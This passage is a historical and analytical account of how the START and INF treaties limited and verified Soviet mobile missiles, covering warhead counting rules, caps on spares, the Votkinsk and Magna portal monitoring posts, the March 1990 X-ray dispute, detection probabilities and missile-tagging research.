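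In September 1989 Secretary of State James Baker announced that the United States would lift the ban if Congress funded the American missiles (*U.S. Changes Missile Stand in Negotiations*, Los Angeles Times). That condition had nothing to do with monitoring, because funding American missiles would not make Soviet ones easier to count.

Some officials then tried to keep part of the ban. In early 1990 they revived a proposal to forbid only mobile missiles with more than one warhead, which the administration had dropped a year earlier largely because Cheney opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missile Minuet* (1990). The proposal would have banned the SS-24 and the rail-based Peacekeeper but allowed the SS-25 and the Midgetman. The monitoring argument for it was good, because an undetected SS-24 adds ten warheads, compared with one for an SS-25. The staff paper that Scowcroft sent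 to Bush had already noted that single-warhead mobile missiles did not pose the same breakout threat.

START as signed permitted both kinds. The United States never fielded either of its mobile missiles, so the Soviet Union had the monopoly Cheney had feared, but it had also accepted inspections.

### Missiles, launchers and deployed missiles

After choosing a limit, the two governments had to define what it covered. Article III of the treaty, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, bases what counts as a missile on how its owner stores and transports it. If the owner moves it in separate stages, as the United States did, only the first stage counts as a missile. If it travels assembled in a canister, as Soviet mobile ICBMs did, the missile and canister together count as one.

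Inspectors could not see inside a canister, so the treaty counted it as containing a missile from the time it first left the plant where workers loaded it until the missile was launched or taken out for elimination. The owner therefore could not avoid the count by claiming that a canister found in a forest was empty. The exception for training models left a gap. The American government's commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* (Federation of American Scientists), says that satellites could not distinguish a canister with a training model from one with a real missile. Training models could also legally be at undeclared sites. If a satellite found a canister at one, the Americans would have to raise the matter in the treaty's joint commission, and the Soviets might offer a visit.

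A deployed launcher always counts as holding one deployed missile, even if a photograph shows it empty. If a crew removes the missile for maintenance and keeps it at the base, the missile still counts as being on the launcher. This prevents the owner from claiming an exemption for an empty launcher and the other side from counting the same missile twice. The missile and its launcher count together as one unit toward the main ceiling.

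A new ICBM or mobile launcher falls under the treaty's limits only when it first leaves its production plant, so the factory gate is the natural place to start a tally. A launcher then counts as deployed when it leaves a loading facility or arrives at a base's maintenance facility, unless it is one of the few spares that the base may keep there.

### Warheads by type

Satellite images cannot show how many warheads a missile carries. START therefore attributes a fixed number of warheads to each missile type, so an analyst who can identify a missile can look up how many it counts for. The SS-24 counts as ten and the SS-25 as one. Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on nearly all the numbers for existing missiles at their summit in December 1987. The treaty forbids either side from testing or deploying a missile with more warheads than its attributed number, and no missile may carry more than ten.

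New types needed a rule, because a government could test a large missile with one warhead and add more later. A new type takes the highest number of reentry vehicles with which its owner has tested it. (A reentry vehicle is the casing that protects a warhead on its way down through the atmosphere.) In most cases there is also a minimum, which depends on throw-weight, the weight that the missile can send towards its targets:

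minimum warheads = 40% of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest tested reentry vehicle, rounded down

The official commentary gives the example of a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kg and reentry vehicles of 100 kg each. Dividing 40 per cent of the throw-weight by the weight of one reentry vehicle gives 4.4, so the missile counts as at least four warheads even if its owner has tested it with two. Modern missiles used about half of their throw-weight for reentry vehicles and the rest for fuel, guidance and the dispensing mechanism, but the Soviets insisted on 40 per cent because some of their designs were less efficient.

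Because these are accounting rules, the treaty's warhead totals can differ greatly from the number of real weapons. Each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range cruise missiles counts as ten warheads but may carry 20 of the missiles, so as many as 1,500 weapons go uncounted. The Soviet equivalent is 1,440. This matters little for monitoring mobile missiles, since the SS-25 actually carried one warhead.

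The attribution rules also left a way to break out of the treaty without hidden missiles. Each side could lower the number of warheads attributed to some of its existing missile types, by up to 1,250 warheads in all. For larger reductions, it had to destroy the platform that holds the reentry vehicles, but the treaty had no measures to verify this and let each side decide exactly what to destroy. Cheney had warned in 1989 that provisions of this kind could give the Soviets a significant breakout capability.

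The main ceilings take effect seven years after the treaty enters into force. The 4,900 limit covers warheads on ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles combined. Warheads counted under the two limits below it in this table also count toward the 4,900.

| What the treaty limits | Ceiling | United States, September 1990 | Soviet Union, September 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers | 1,600 | 2,246 | 2,500 |
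| All attributed warheads | 6,000 | 10,563 | 10,271 |
| Warheads on deployed ICBMs and submarine missiles | 4,900 | 8,210 | 9,416 |
| Warheads on deployed mobile ICBMs | 1,100 | 0 | Under 1,100 |
| Warheads on deployed heavy ICBMs | 1,540 | 0 | 3,080 |

The ceiling of 1,100 warheads would allow 110 SS-24s on trains, 1,100 SS-25s on trucks, or a mixture. An SS-24 in a silo does not count towards it. The number came from bargaining over the size of forces. In 1989 the Soviets had proposed 1,600 warheads, while American officials were considering figures between 500 and 1,000. A limit of 500 would have been just enough for 50 Peacekeepers on trains, and the staff paper put the minimum at 800 if the United States also wanted the Midgetman. According to the paper, once each side had several hundred launchers, keeping the Soviets from having more mobile missiles than the United States planned to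 build mattered more than verification or breakout.

### Caps on spares

The main ceilings cover only deployed missiles, so a country could comply with them and still stockpile missiles in storage. The United States had sought comprehensive limits on non-deployed missiles, but it withdrew the proposal because it wanted to keep missiles for tests, replacements and space launches. The final START treaty caps the number of non-deployed missiles only for mobile ICBMs. The second part of the government's commentary, *START I*, confirms that there is no numerical limit on other non-deployed missiles, and that a party may keep a missile removed from a destroyed silo.

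Negotiators could rely on counting launchers for silo-based missiles because a spare missile is of little use without a silo, and satellite images show how many silos exist and whether new ones are being dug. A spare mobile missile needs only a truck or a railcar, so negotiators had to limit the mobile missiles themselves.

Each side may have up to 250 non-deployed missiles for mobile launchers, of which at most 125 may be for rail launchers. It may also have up to 110 non-deployed mobile launchers, of which at most 18 may be for rail. The cap of 250 missiles is the only provision in START that requires anyone to destroy a ballistic missile, because a party that exceeds it must eliminate the surplus.

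The one exemption is that if a government retires a whole type of single-warhead mobile missile and gives up its operational launchers, the missiles no longer count towards the 250. In practice this meant the SS-25. It would let Russia legally keep a large stock of retired SS-25s, but only at permitted locations and with no launchers in the field to fire them.

### What the spares could add

The caps allow a rough calculation of how far a government could break out with the spares that it was legally allowed to hold. Suppose that the Soviets filled every allowance, with SS-24s as the rail missiles and SS-25s as the road missiles. The warheads on the spare missiles would be:

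125 × 10 + 125 × 1 = 1,375

That is more than the whole ceiling for deployed mobile ICBMs. But the missiles need launchers, and 110 spare launchers with at most 18 for rail leave 92 for road. The number of warheads that they could fire at once is:

18 × 10 + 92 × 1 = 272

In a first salvo, then, the spares could add warheads equal to about a quarter of the mobile ceiling, or 4.5 per cent of the 6,000 warheads allowed in total. The shortage of launchers, especially rail launchers, keeps the number down. The following table shows how much the separate caps on rail missiles and launchers matter.

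| Spare force | Warheads on spare missiles | Warheads the spare launchers could fire at once |
|---|---|---|
| 250 missiles and 110 launchers, with no separate rail caps and all SS-24s | 2,500 | 1,100 |
| START's caps, filled completely | 1,375 | 272 |
| SS-25s only | 250 | 110 |

Without the separate caps, a government could have doubled its mobile force from its legal spares. Even 272 warheads is probably too high for a surprise breakout. The 110 launchers include up to 40 at training sites, with only training models on board, and up to 20 mobile ones at test ranges. If the Soviets used both allowances in full, 50 launchers would remain. With 18 of those for rail, they could fire 212 warheads. Crews would have to bring real missiles to the other 60 launchers before they could fire the rest.

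Reloading changes the calculation because a surviving launcher can fire again. After the 110 spare launchers had fired, 107 SS-24s and 33 SS-25s would remain in storage, with 1,103 warheads. The deployed launchers would also have fired by then and could be reloaded. If the Soviets had used their whole ceiling for SS-24s on trains, they would have 110 deployed rail launchers, enough for all 107 remaining SS-24s. In a long war, the number of stored warheads they could fire might rise from 272 towards 1,375.

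START tries to slow reloading. It bans rapid reload and the equipment for it. A base for mobile missiles may keep only two spare missiles of each type at its maintenance facility, stored separately from any spare launchers, and storage depots must be at least 100 km from the areas where the missiles are deployed. The treaty also limits each side to 30 transporter-loaders, the vehicles that carry a replacement missile to a road launcher and load it. If each carried one SS-25, the first round of reloading in the field would add 30 warheads. The treaty bans transporter-loaders for rail missiles and for road missiles with several warheads. SS-24s carry 1,070 of the 1,103 warheads left in storage, and their trains would probably have to collect the missiles from a fixed facility, which an enemy would have every reason to attack.

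A government at war would not obey a ban on reloading, but if it had complied in peacetime, it would lack the vehicles and trained crews to reload. But the treaty's rules affect only equipment that monitors can find, and a few cranes are easier to hide than a few hundred missiles.

All these figures depend on the declared number of spares being true, which satellites could not confirm. In November 1990, Baker wrote to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, about permanent monitoring at the plants that made ICBMs subject to the limits on spares. He called this one of the most important and difficult issues left in the negotiations (U.S. State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1990). The cap of 250 would be hard to enforce unless the Americans knew how many missiles were leaving the factories.

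## Watching the factory gate at Votkinsk

American inspectors had been living outside the missile plant at Votkinsk for more than two years when Baker wrote to Shevardnadze in November 1990 about monitoring such plants. They were there under the INF Treaty to make sure that no SS-20s left the factory. Under START, their successors would count permitted missiles as they came out.

### Twenty centimetres

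Votkinsk was a closed city of 100,000 people in the Urals. Its Machine Building Plant had assembled the SS-12, SS-20 and SS-23, all banned by the INF Treaty, and was still assembling the SS-25. The SS-20 and the SS-25 had nearly identical first stages. Their canisters were also similar in size and weight, and they left the plant in similar railcars, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the online text of a chapter from Harahan's official history. An inspector watching a closed railcar go by could not tell which missile was inside.

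The best clue was the second stage, which was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on the SS-25. Inspectors could rely on it because Article VI of the treaty (U.S. Department of State, *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, 1987) let each side go on producing a missile with one stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned missile, provided that no other stage was similar. The Soviets needed this exception for the first stage, so the second stage had to be different. The difference was only 20 centimetres, or 7 per cent, and inspectors had to detect it inside a sealed canister.

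The United States could monitor a Soviet plant only because the plant made a permitted missile that looked like a banned one, and Soviet negotiators named Votkinsk as that plant. If the Soviet Union had stopped assembling such missiles for 12 consecutive months after the treaty's second year, both countries would have lost the right to watch each other's gates until assembly resumed.

### Thirty people outside the fence

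The treaty allowed up to 30 inspectors to watch the plant's exits 24 hours a day for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant. Colonel Douglas Englund of the US Army led the first team of 24 to Votkinsk on 2 July 1988.

The American inspectors' compound covered about two and a half acres and stood 50 yards from the main exit, where a railway line and a road left the plant. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, each shift had a duty officer and three inspectors, who worked in pairs. Soviet escorts attended whenever the Americans measured anything. At the end of each month, the team compiled its measurements into a report, with an original copy for each government.

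The inspectors also walked the 4.7-kilometre perimeter. Under rules the two governments later put in writing, the inspectors had to announce each patrol in advance and could check only that the fence was intact and that nobody had moved anything over or through it. Announcing the patrols made them less useful, but the Soviets also had to get agreement before repairing the fence. Anyone smuggling out a missile about 17 metres long would have had to open a large gap, move the missile away without using the normal road or railway, and hide the damage before the next patrol.

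Most of the inspectors worked for a contractor, and the rest worked for the On-Site Inspection Agency, which the US government had created in January 1988. A military task force had recommended this arrangement partly because its leader had instructions to keep the new agency small. According to the Federation of American Scientists text, the Hughes Technical Services Company won a $1.8 million contract in June 1988 to operate and maintain the post, and it supplied up to 23 of the 30 people, including engineers, electronics technicians, linguists, physician assistants and chefs. Military officers and civilian officials from the agency filled the other jobs, including site commander and treaty specialist.

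The contract was only part of the cost. In January 1989 the US Air Force made ten cargo flights to Izhevsk, the nearest large city, where the temperature was about −39°C. The United States also paid for its own monitoring equipment and the structure that held the X-ray system. The Soviet Union paid for a heated building where inspectors could examine missiles, and transport within 50 km of the site.

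Phyllis Sanders, an American nurse who arrived in February 1991, later described the work in a letter. The inspectors worked 12-hour shifts in a small metal building full of equipment, watching the traffic that came out of the plant. They had to ask a full day ahead to leave the compound, and the Soviets refused about as often as they agreed.

### The Soviet post in Utah

The Soviet Union received a similar right at Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, one of the American missiles that the INF Treaty banned. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* notes that production of those motors had ended in June 1987, a year before the treaty entered into force. The United States made no equivalent of the SS-25, a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, but its negotiators offered Magna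 because the Soviets wanted equal treatment.

The Soviet inspectors watched a busier gate, at a Hercules Corporation plant that still made other rocket motors. Each week, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left. Hercules put a nine-foot double fence around the plant's 185 acres, and the US government built a single road for any vehicle large enough to carry a Pershing II's first stage. Smaller vehicles could also use two other exits. At first the Soviets had no electronic equipment and checked vehicles by eye, with a tape measure and a fixed measuring rod.

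Soviet inspectors looked for cargo at least 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter, the dimensions of the Pershing II's first stage, according to the Federation of American Scientists text. The two governments lowered the minimum length to 3.25 metres in December 1989. Because stopping vehicles at a working explosives plant could be dangerous, the procedure made an exception for those carrying nitroglycerin. Once inspectors had measured one vehicle of each type, others of that type could leave without stopping if the Americans gave 30 minutes' notice.

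The Soviets chose not to install an X-ray system at Magna. They did not need one as long as they could look directly at every missile stage above the size limit. The Americans at Votkinsk could open only a few canisters a year. The two posts had equal standing in the treaty, but each side used methods suited to the missiles it was looking for.

Monitoring the rocket motor plant at Magna did not ease Soviet concern about sea-launched cruise missiles, because inspectors there could not see what the cruise missile factories were making.

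Reciprocity affected even the inspectors' living arrangements. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often asked how the Americans were treating their colleagues in Magna, Utah, and the American commanders flew there to find out. The United States built the Soviets a $1.6 million apartment complex with a swimming pool and tennis court, and the treaty required the Soviet Union to pay for it. The Soviet inspectors moved in on 18 April 1989, about two weeks after the Americans moved into their permanent quarters at Votkinsk.

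### How a missile left the plant

The two governments needed 18 months of practice to settle all the details. On 21 December 1989 they signed the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which sets out the procedure for each vehicle leaving Votkinsk.

First, the Soviets had to tell the Americans when a railcar at least 14 metres long would reach the gate and whether it carried a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20. They had to make this declaration at least 30 minutes before the railcar arrived. For trucks, the 14-metre threshold applied to the cargo section.

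The railcar then passed through the monitoring area at no more than 10 km an hour, while infrared beams measured its outside dimensions. If it was shorter than 14 metres, it could leave. If it was longer and the Soviets had not declared a missile, the inspectors could look inside. If the Soviets had declared one, the inspectors looked inside, measured the canister's length and diameter, and prepared to X-ray it.

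The treaty also allowed the Americans to weigh vehicles. American officials watched a test of rail scales at Votkinsk in the spring of 1988 but decided not to install any. The Memorandum confirmed that vehicles leaving the site "shall not be weighed" and gave inspectors the right to look inside the long vehicles. Either government could bring back weighing, in place of these interior checks, after six months' notice and agreement on the scales.

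This was probably a good exchange for the Americans. Scales might have shown that a supposedly empty railcar held something heavy, but inspectors could also learn that by looking inside. Scales would have been less useful for telling an SS-20 from an SS-25, because the canisters had similar weights.

The 14-metre threshold could stop the plant from openly shipping complete SS-20s, but it could not stop workers from taking a missile apart and sending it out in pieces. An SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and would have fitted easily into a vehicle that inspectors had to let through. The workers would then have needed a secret site outside the fence to assemble and test the missile, along with the equipment and skilled staff to do it.

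### What CargoScan could see

CargoScan was a commercial X-ray system large enough to scan a railcar. A cable pulled the car slowly past the source, a linear accelerator that fired electrons at a target to produce high-energy X-rays. Detectors on the far side recorded how much of the beam passed through the car.

The Soviets had proposed sensors and imaging devices during the negotiations, but they did not want the Americans to learn how the SS-25 worked. The Memorandum therefore limited the image to strips along the top and bottom of the missile and excluded a band 139 cm high along its centre. The strips were 339 cm long, covering the SS-25's 307 cm second stage plus 25 cm at one end and 7 cm at the other. At the agreed speed of 15 to 18 cm a second, the exposure took about 20 seconds.

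The strips had to show the four points near the ends of the second stage where its casing began to curve. Inspectors could measure the length between those points without seeing most of what was inside the motor. Each pixel nominally covered 7.2 mm, so the 20-centimetre difference between the two missiles would span about 28 pixels. That was more than enough to tell the two second stages apart, if the equipment worked and the image included both ends.

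Soviet officials put markers on the railcar to show where the American inspectors should turn the beam on and off. They also attached radiation detectors to the outside, which both sides read afterwards to check that the beam had not reached a forbidden part of the missile. If it had, the inspectors had to erase the image while the Soviets watched, then take another. The inspectors could also retake an image that missed the agreed part of the second stage. They kept each accepted image on file at the gate and made two paper copies, which an inspector and a Soviet escort signed.

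Under the Memorandum, if CargoScan failed and the Americans could not repair it within four hours, the railcar could leave without an X-ray unless the Soviets had caused the fault or it was due to circumstances beyond anyone's control. A failure of the American equipment at the right moment could therefore have let a missile through, but the inspectors had another way to look inside the railcar.

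### Eight openings a year

The inspectors could ask the Soviets to open the front of a missile canister up to eight times in each treaty year and look inside. The treaty gave them this right because the plant might ship an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister. Until CargoScan began working in March 1990, they had no other way to see inside a declared missile's canister.

How much protection did eight openings give by themselves? Suppose that 80 missiles leave the plant in a year and 10 of them are SS-20s in disguise. The inspectors choose eight canisters at random. The first has a 70 in 80 chance of being legal. If it is, 69 of the remaining 79 are legal, and so on. The probability of finding at least one SS-20 is:

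1 − (70/80 × 69/79 × 68/78 × … × 63/73) ≈ 0.67

The inspectors would therefore have about a 67 per cent chance of catching the plant that year. The chance depends heavily on how many illegal missiles the plant tries to send:

| Illegal missiles among 80 | Chance that eight random openings find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 20 | 91% |

If a plant sent out 10 illegal missiles a year, the inspectors would need 20 openings a year instead of eight to raise the chance of discovery from 67 to 95 per cent. But the plant would take that risk again each year it cheated. With eight openings a year, the chance of at least one discovery would be about 97 per cent if the plant sent out 10 SS-20s a year for three years. If it sent out only one a year for 13 years, the chance would still be about 75 per cent, and the plant would have gained at most 13 missiles.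 Eight openings a year would probably miss a single missile, but they would be a reasonable defence against a programme large enough to matter militarily.

The calculation assumes that the Soviets cannot predict which canisters the inspectors will open. This becomes harder to ensure near the end of the treaty year. If the inspectors used their eighth and last opening in January, the Soviets would know that no more canisters would be opened until the new treaty year began in June. The inspectors would do better to keep at least one opening in reserve, even if they never used it. They also had to avoid a regular pattern, such as opening every tenth canister.

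The risk of discovery might also deter some governments more than others. A government caught with an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister could not explain it as a counting error. A 10 per cent chance of being caught might deter a government that wanted only one more missile, but it might not deter one that expected the treaty to collapse soon anyway.

Once CargoScan was working, the inspectors could X-ray every declared missile instead of relying on random choice. The openings became a second check that would still work if the American electronics failed in the Urals winter.

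### The railcar of March 1990

The CargoScan X-ray machine was late: by June 1989, a year after the treaty entered into force, Soviet engineers had not finished the building and Soviet officials had not approved the technical documents, according to the Federation of American Scientists text. The United States would not regard its inspection system at Votkinsk as fully operational until the machine worked. Senator Helms and other opponents of the treaty cited the delay as evidence that nobody could verify peace with the Soviet Union, according to The Moscow Times (2015).

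All the modules were in place by mid-November. The two governments signed the Memorandum in December, and in January 1990 the Americans installed the X-ray source, tested the system and declared it ready. The Soviets disagreed, and the Federation of American Scientists text describes in detail what followed.

In late February Soviet officials raised questions about how the Americans would store data on magnetic tape, how the two sides would operate the system together, and whether the X-rays were safe. They probably objected to tape for reasons of secrecy, because a tape could hold more information than a signed paper print. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American site commander, answered each point and cited the Memorandum, which was only about ten weeks old, but the Soviets still disagreed.

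On 1 March the Soviets announced that a railcar carrying a missile would leave the plant. Peterson's inspectors looked at the railcar, measured it by hand, confirmed that it contained a missile, and asked to scan it. The Soviets refused to move it to CargoScan. Neither side wanted to give way, so they agreed to put the railcar in the heated inspection building inside the American compound. American inspectors watched it constantly while officials in Washington and Moscow discussed the problem.

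The railcar stayed there until the evening of 9 March. Plant officials then announced that they were taking it out of the American area immediately, and that more missiles would leave without X-rays. Peterson declared that the Soviets had denied the United States its rights under the treaty. He had photographs taken and asked the Soviets to open the canister under the eight-a-year rule, which they did. Later that day the Soviets moved out two more railcars with missiles despite American objections. The inspectors had examined them by hand but had not X-rayed them.

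Baker protested to Shevardnadze. The two governments sent a team of experts to Votkinsk, with George Look leading the Americans and Lev Kokurin the Soviets. Over five days they reviewed the technical and operating procedures with the inspectors and plant representatives. The Americans accepted some changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what CargoScan could do under the Memorandum, and the Soviets agreed to let the system start operating. By the end of March the inspectors were X-raying railcars carrying missiles out of the plant.

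The military risk from the episode was small. The Americans had looked inside the first canister, so only two missiles left in canisters that had been neither X-rayed nor opened. If both had been SS-20s, they would have carried six warheads between them. Every missile that left Votkinsk in the previous 20 months had also gone without an X-ray.

The dispute was serious because it showed how much the inspectors depended on their hosts. They could observe and protest, but the Soviets controlled the locomotive. If the plant could suspend an agreed inspection whenever its officials disputed a procedure, the Americans would never know which of their rights they could use the following week. On 9 March, the right to open a canister mattered more than the modest odds calculated for it suggest, because Peterson could use it at once on the missile in dispute, without CargoScan.

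After March 1990 the inspections at both plants settled down. American and Soviet START negotiators followed them closely because they expected to include something similar in their treaty.

### From looking for one missile to counting all of them

Under the INF Treaty, the inspectors at Votkinsk had to establish only that none of the missiles leaving the factory was an SS-20. The Soviet Union could ship any number of SS-25s without violating the treaty.

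START made the number important. Article XI gave each side the right to monitor plants that made missiles for mobile launchers, so that it could confirm how many they produced. Inspectors at the gate could add each new missile to their tally at the moment when START's limits began to apply to it. Leaving aside training models and other special cases, the calculation was:

missiles at the end of the year = missiles at the start + missiles that left the plant − missiles launched or destroyed

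Suppose Russia began the year with 400 mobile ICBMs, 30 new ones left the plant, and Russia launched 5 and destroyed 15. It should have 410 at the end of the year. If it declared only 400, the Americans would ask what had happened to the other 10. Without monitoring at the gate, they would have had to accept Russia's figure for new production or estimate it from satellite photographs.

Brooks, the START negotiator, later said the monitoring dated from a time when Americans worried about large numbers of spare missiles and launchers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes him as adding that this had not turned out to be a real problem.

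The new purpose also changed the most likely form of cheating. Under INF, a plant would declare an SS-20 as an SS-25. Under START, it would do better to ship the missile undeclared, as ordinary freight. A long railcar that supposedly held machinery therefore deserved as much attention as one with a declared missile. If inspectors missed a railcar, their tally could also stay wrong for years. The two missiles that left without X-rays in March 1990 were a problem under INF because the Americans had not confirmed what they were, but the Americans had at least counted them, which was what mattered for START.

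Some accounts of START place American inspectors at the gates of two Soviet plants, and others only at Votkinsk. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the US agency that took over the inspectors' work, monitoring began in January 1995 at both Votkinsk and the plant in Pavlograd, Ukraine, that had assembled the SS-24. Monitoring at Pavlograd ended on 31 May 1995, after about five months, and Votkinsk was the only monitored plant for most of the years that followed.

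START's wording may have added to the confusion. The U.S. Department of State's *Notification Protocol* for the treaty lists "any facility subject to continuous monitoring" separately from "any monitored facility". This suggests a plant could be open to monitoring before, or without, a permanent team at its gate. By 2009 the parties needed arrangements for closing only one post. Their agreement, published by the New Zealand news site Scoop, refers to "the monitored facility at Votkinsk".

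Both treaties applied at that gate for more than six years. A U.S. Department of Defense list of START agreements includes one on conducting both kinds of monitoring at Votkinsk at the same time. INF monitoring ended there and at Magna on 31 May 2001, when the 13-year inspection period ended. START inspectors stayed at Votkinsk until that treaty expired in December 2009.

### What stayed out of sight

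The inspectors could not count missiles that had left the plant before inspections began. If the Soviet Union had hidden 100 SS-20s in a depot the previous winter, the inspectors at Votkinsk would not have found them. If Russia had declared 400 mobile missiles at the start of START but owned 450, the tally would also have been 50 too low, even if the inspectors had counted every later departure correctly. Inspectors at a chip factory would likewise miss the chips it had already sold.

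The inspectors at Votkinsk could not see other plants. The INF Treaty gave the United States only one permanent post in the Soviet Union, so a secret assembly hall a few hundred kilometres away would have had no inspectors. START extended permanent monitoring to plants that made mobile ICBMs, but only those the Soviet Union declared. The United States still had to rely on satellites, informants and other inspections to find an undeclared plant.

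Monitors at the gate also could not count launchers, the vehicles that fire the missiles, because the SS-20's launchers came from a separate factory. Americans could visit that factory but had no permanent post there. During visits, they could recognise an SS-20 launcher by its six axles. Counting the missiles that left Votkinsk would still help to limit the number of spares.

The fence also hid what happened inside the plant. Workers could assemble missiles and keep them there, outside START's count. Those missiles would be hard to use secretly, because they would have to leave past the inspectors on one railway line or one road. The Americans might not know how many missiles the plant had stored, but a sudden rush of departures would warn them that the Soviets were preparing something.

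Despite these gaps, watching the gate made cheating harder. Before July 1988, the Soviets could have made extra SS-20s at Votkinsk, which already had the assembly hall, trained workers, suppliers and railway connection. Once Americans were watching, the Soviets would have needed a second, secret plant. How much security the gate provided depended on how hard that plant would be to build and hide. Making a solid-fuel missile with a first stage weighing many tonnes took far more than a few trucks and a rented warehouse, so illegal production would have been hard to move.

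The inspectors at the gate lost sight of each missile once it left the plant. They could record that the plant had shipped an SS-25 on a particular day, but another American team that found an SS-25 at a base two years later could not tell from that record whether it was the same missile. To match the missile at the base to the one in the record, the two governments needed a way to identify each missile wherever it went.

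## Numbering every missile

If every permitted missile carried a tag, an inspector could tell whether a missile at a distant base was permitted without having tracked it from the factory. Fetter and Garwin worked out the theory in 1989, during the START talks. Once all the legal missiles have tags, a limit of 500 missiles becomes a ban on untagged ones, so a single untagged missile proves a violation, as a single SS-20 would have done under the INF Treaty.

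Without tags, inspectors who visit one site after another may count the same missile twice, as can also happen with satellite images. They could avoid this by visiting every site on the same day, but that would take many inspectors and escorts and would show the other side where the whole force was. With tags, they can check each missile separately without knowing where the others are.

The alternative was to fence the missiles in. Fetter and Garwin considered ten deployment areas with 100 mobile missiles each, spread out enough to survive an attack. The fences would have to total at least 2,000 km, and a fence with sensors might cost a million dollars per kilometre.

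### What a tag has to do

A tagging system needs one tag for each permitted weapon, a bond that ties each tag to one particular weapon, and a way to test whether a tag is genuine. The owner can put any extra tags on illegal missiles, and if it can forge tags, it can make as many as it likes.

Binding a tag to a single weapon is difficult because the owner may be able to remove the part that carries it. Fetter and Garwin give the example of a tag fixed permanently to the fender of a tank. The owner could unbolt the fender and move it from tank to tank, getting each one past the inspectors with the same tag. A tag on the turret would work better, since the turret accounts for much of the tank's value and is difficult to remove or hide. The equivalent part of a missile is its first stage, but that is usually inside a canister.

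The tag also must not help an enemy find the missile, as a constant radio beacon would. One compromise was a beacon that transmitted at random, about once every ten days. If each missile moved daily, the other side would know the current position of only about a tenth of the force. A safer tag would answer an infrared signal sent from a few tens of metres away, as a television responds to its remote control.

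Electronic tags could be hard to forge even if the owner recorded every reading. In one design, the inspecting country would load each tag with a series of secret numbers and keep a copy. At each reading, the tag would transmit its serial number, the number of times inspectors had read it, and the next secret number, which it would then erase. Earlier readings would not reveal the next number to a forger. To reassure the owner that the tags contained no homing device, the inspecting country could supply twice as many as needed and let the owner take half of them apart.

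### A hundred untagged missiles

Fetter and Garwin used an example to argue that a few inspections a year would be enough. An owner illegally puts 100 untagged missiles in a deployment area. Each inspection covers a random 1 per cent of the area, and the inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of finding any missile that is there. The chance that one inspection finds a particular illegal missile is therefore 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002. The chance that it finds at least one of the 100 is:

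1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

With four inspections a year for two years, the chance rises to:

1 − 0.998⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80

The number of legal missiles in the area does not change this result. Without tags, the legal missiles would make the illegal ones almost impossible to detect. With 1,000 legal missiles, eight inspections would find 16 missiles on average if the owner was honest and 17.6 if it had 100 extra. Chance alone would often move the total by four in either direction.

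The weakest assumption is that the illegal missiles are in the area that the inspectors search. An owner that keeps most of them elsewhere runs much less risk:

| Untagged missiles in the area | Chance that one inspection finds any | Chance that eight inspections find any |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 80% |
| 50 | 10% | 55% |
| 10 | 2% | 15% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

The calculation also assumes that the missiles are scattered independently. If all 100 stood together in one clearing, inspectors who searched it would almost certainly find some of them, but each inspection would have only a 1 per cent chance of covering the clearing. Eight inspections would then find a missile about 8 per cent of the time. Grouping the missiles would, however, give an enemy a single target. Better camouflage might have fewer drawbacks. If it reduced the chance of finding a missile in the searched area from 20 to 5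 per cent, the chance of finding at least one over eight inspections would fall from 80 to 33 per cent.

Missiles can also leave before inspectors arrive. START allowed units to disperse within an hour after an inspection was announced, according to Woolf's chapter in Podvig. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, recalled that Russia's ability to "flush the mobile missiles out of range" had caused many frustrated exchanges in the treaty's joint commission. Those missiles were presumably legal, but an illegal one could have left with them.

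Even an inspection in the right place depends on the owner's cooperation. Fetter and Garwin thought that an owner with an untagged missile on site would probably find an excuse to delay or refuse the visit. The inspectors would then have only the refusal as evidence, and honest owners sometimes refuse too. Soviet officials at Votkinsk blocked an agreed X-ray in March 1990 over points of procedure. Fetter and Garwin also worried that, once tags existed, other countries would accept only an untagged missile as proof of a violation, although inspectors were unlikely ever to be shown one.

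### The laboratory tags

According to Jim Fuller's *US START TID Development Program* (2006), the United States spent about $30 million over six years developing tags for START. Fuller managed the Energy Department's part of the work from 1990 to 1992. The laboratories assumed that a cheater would have great technical skill, an unlimited budget and years alone with the tag.

Sandia National Laboratories developed the best-known design, the reflective particle tag. A technician spread clear plastic containing flakes of a shiny iron mineral on the missile. The flakes settled at random, so no two tags looked alike. A reading device lit the tag from 20 angles, photographed the glints at each angle, and compared the pictures with those that inspectors had taken when they applied the tag. A forger would have to reproduce the position and tilt of every flake. Tolk writes in *Reflective particle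 technology for identification of critical components* that the tags were designed to resist copying and transfer even after years in the hands of a determined adversary.

American officials demonstrated the tag to the Soviet delegation in 1989. Around that time, according to Fuller, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory defeated the first version in a test it quietly ran for the Joint Staff. The programme then became larger and more systematic, with one laboratory developing each tag and another trying to beat it.

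The Defense Nuclear Agency hired a contractor, BDM, to test the designs and prepare them for production. The contractor's report, Hill, Dreasei and McCann (1994), in *Tagging RDT&E*, describes what it found:

| Design and laboratory | What identified the missile | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective particle tag, Sandia | Glints from mineral flakes in clear plastic | Ten working prototype systems; an improved version did better in tests in April 1992 |
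| Ultrasonic tag, Pacific Northwest | Echoes from random irregularities inside a composite motor case | Each pattern was unique, but the reader too often rejected a genuine match |
| STAR seal, Livermore | Light leaking between the glass fibres of a closed loop | Faulty connectors and a faulty scanner prevented a full test |
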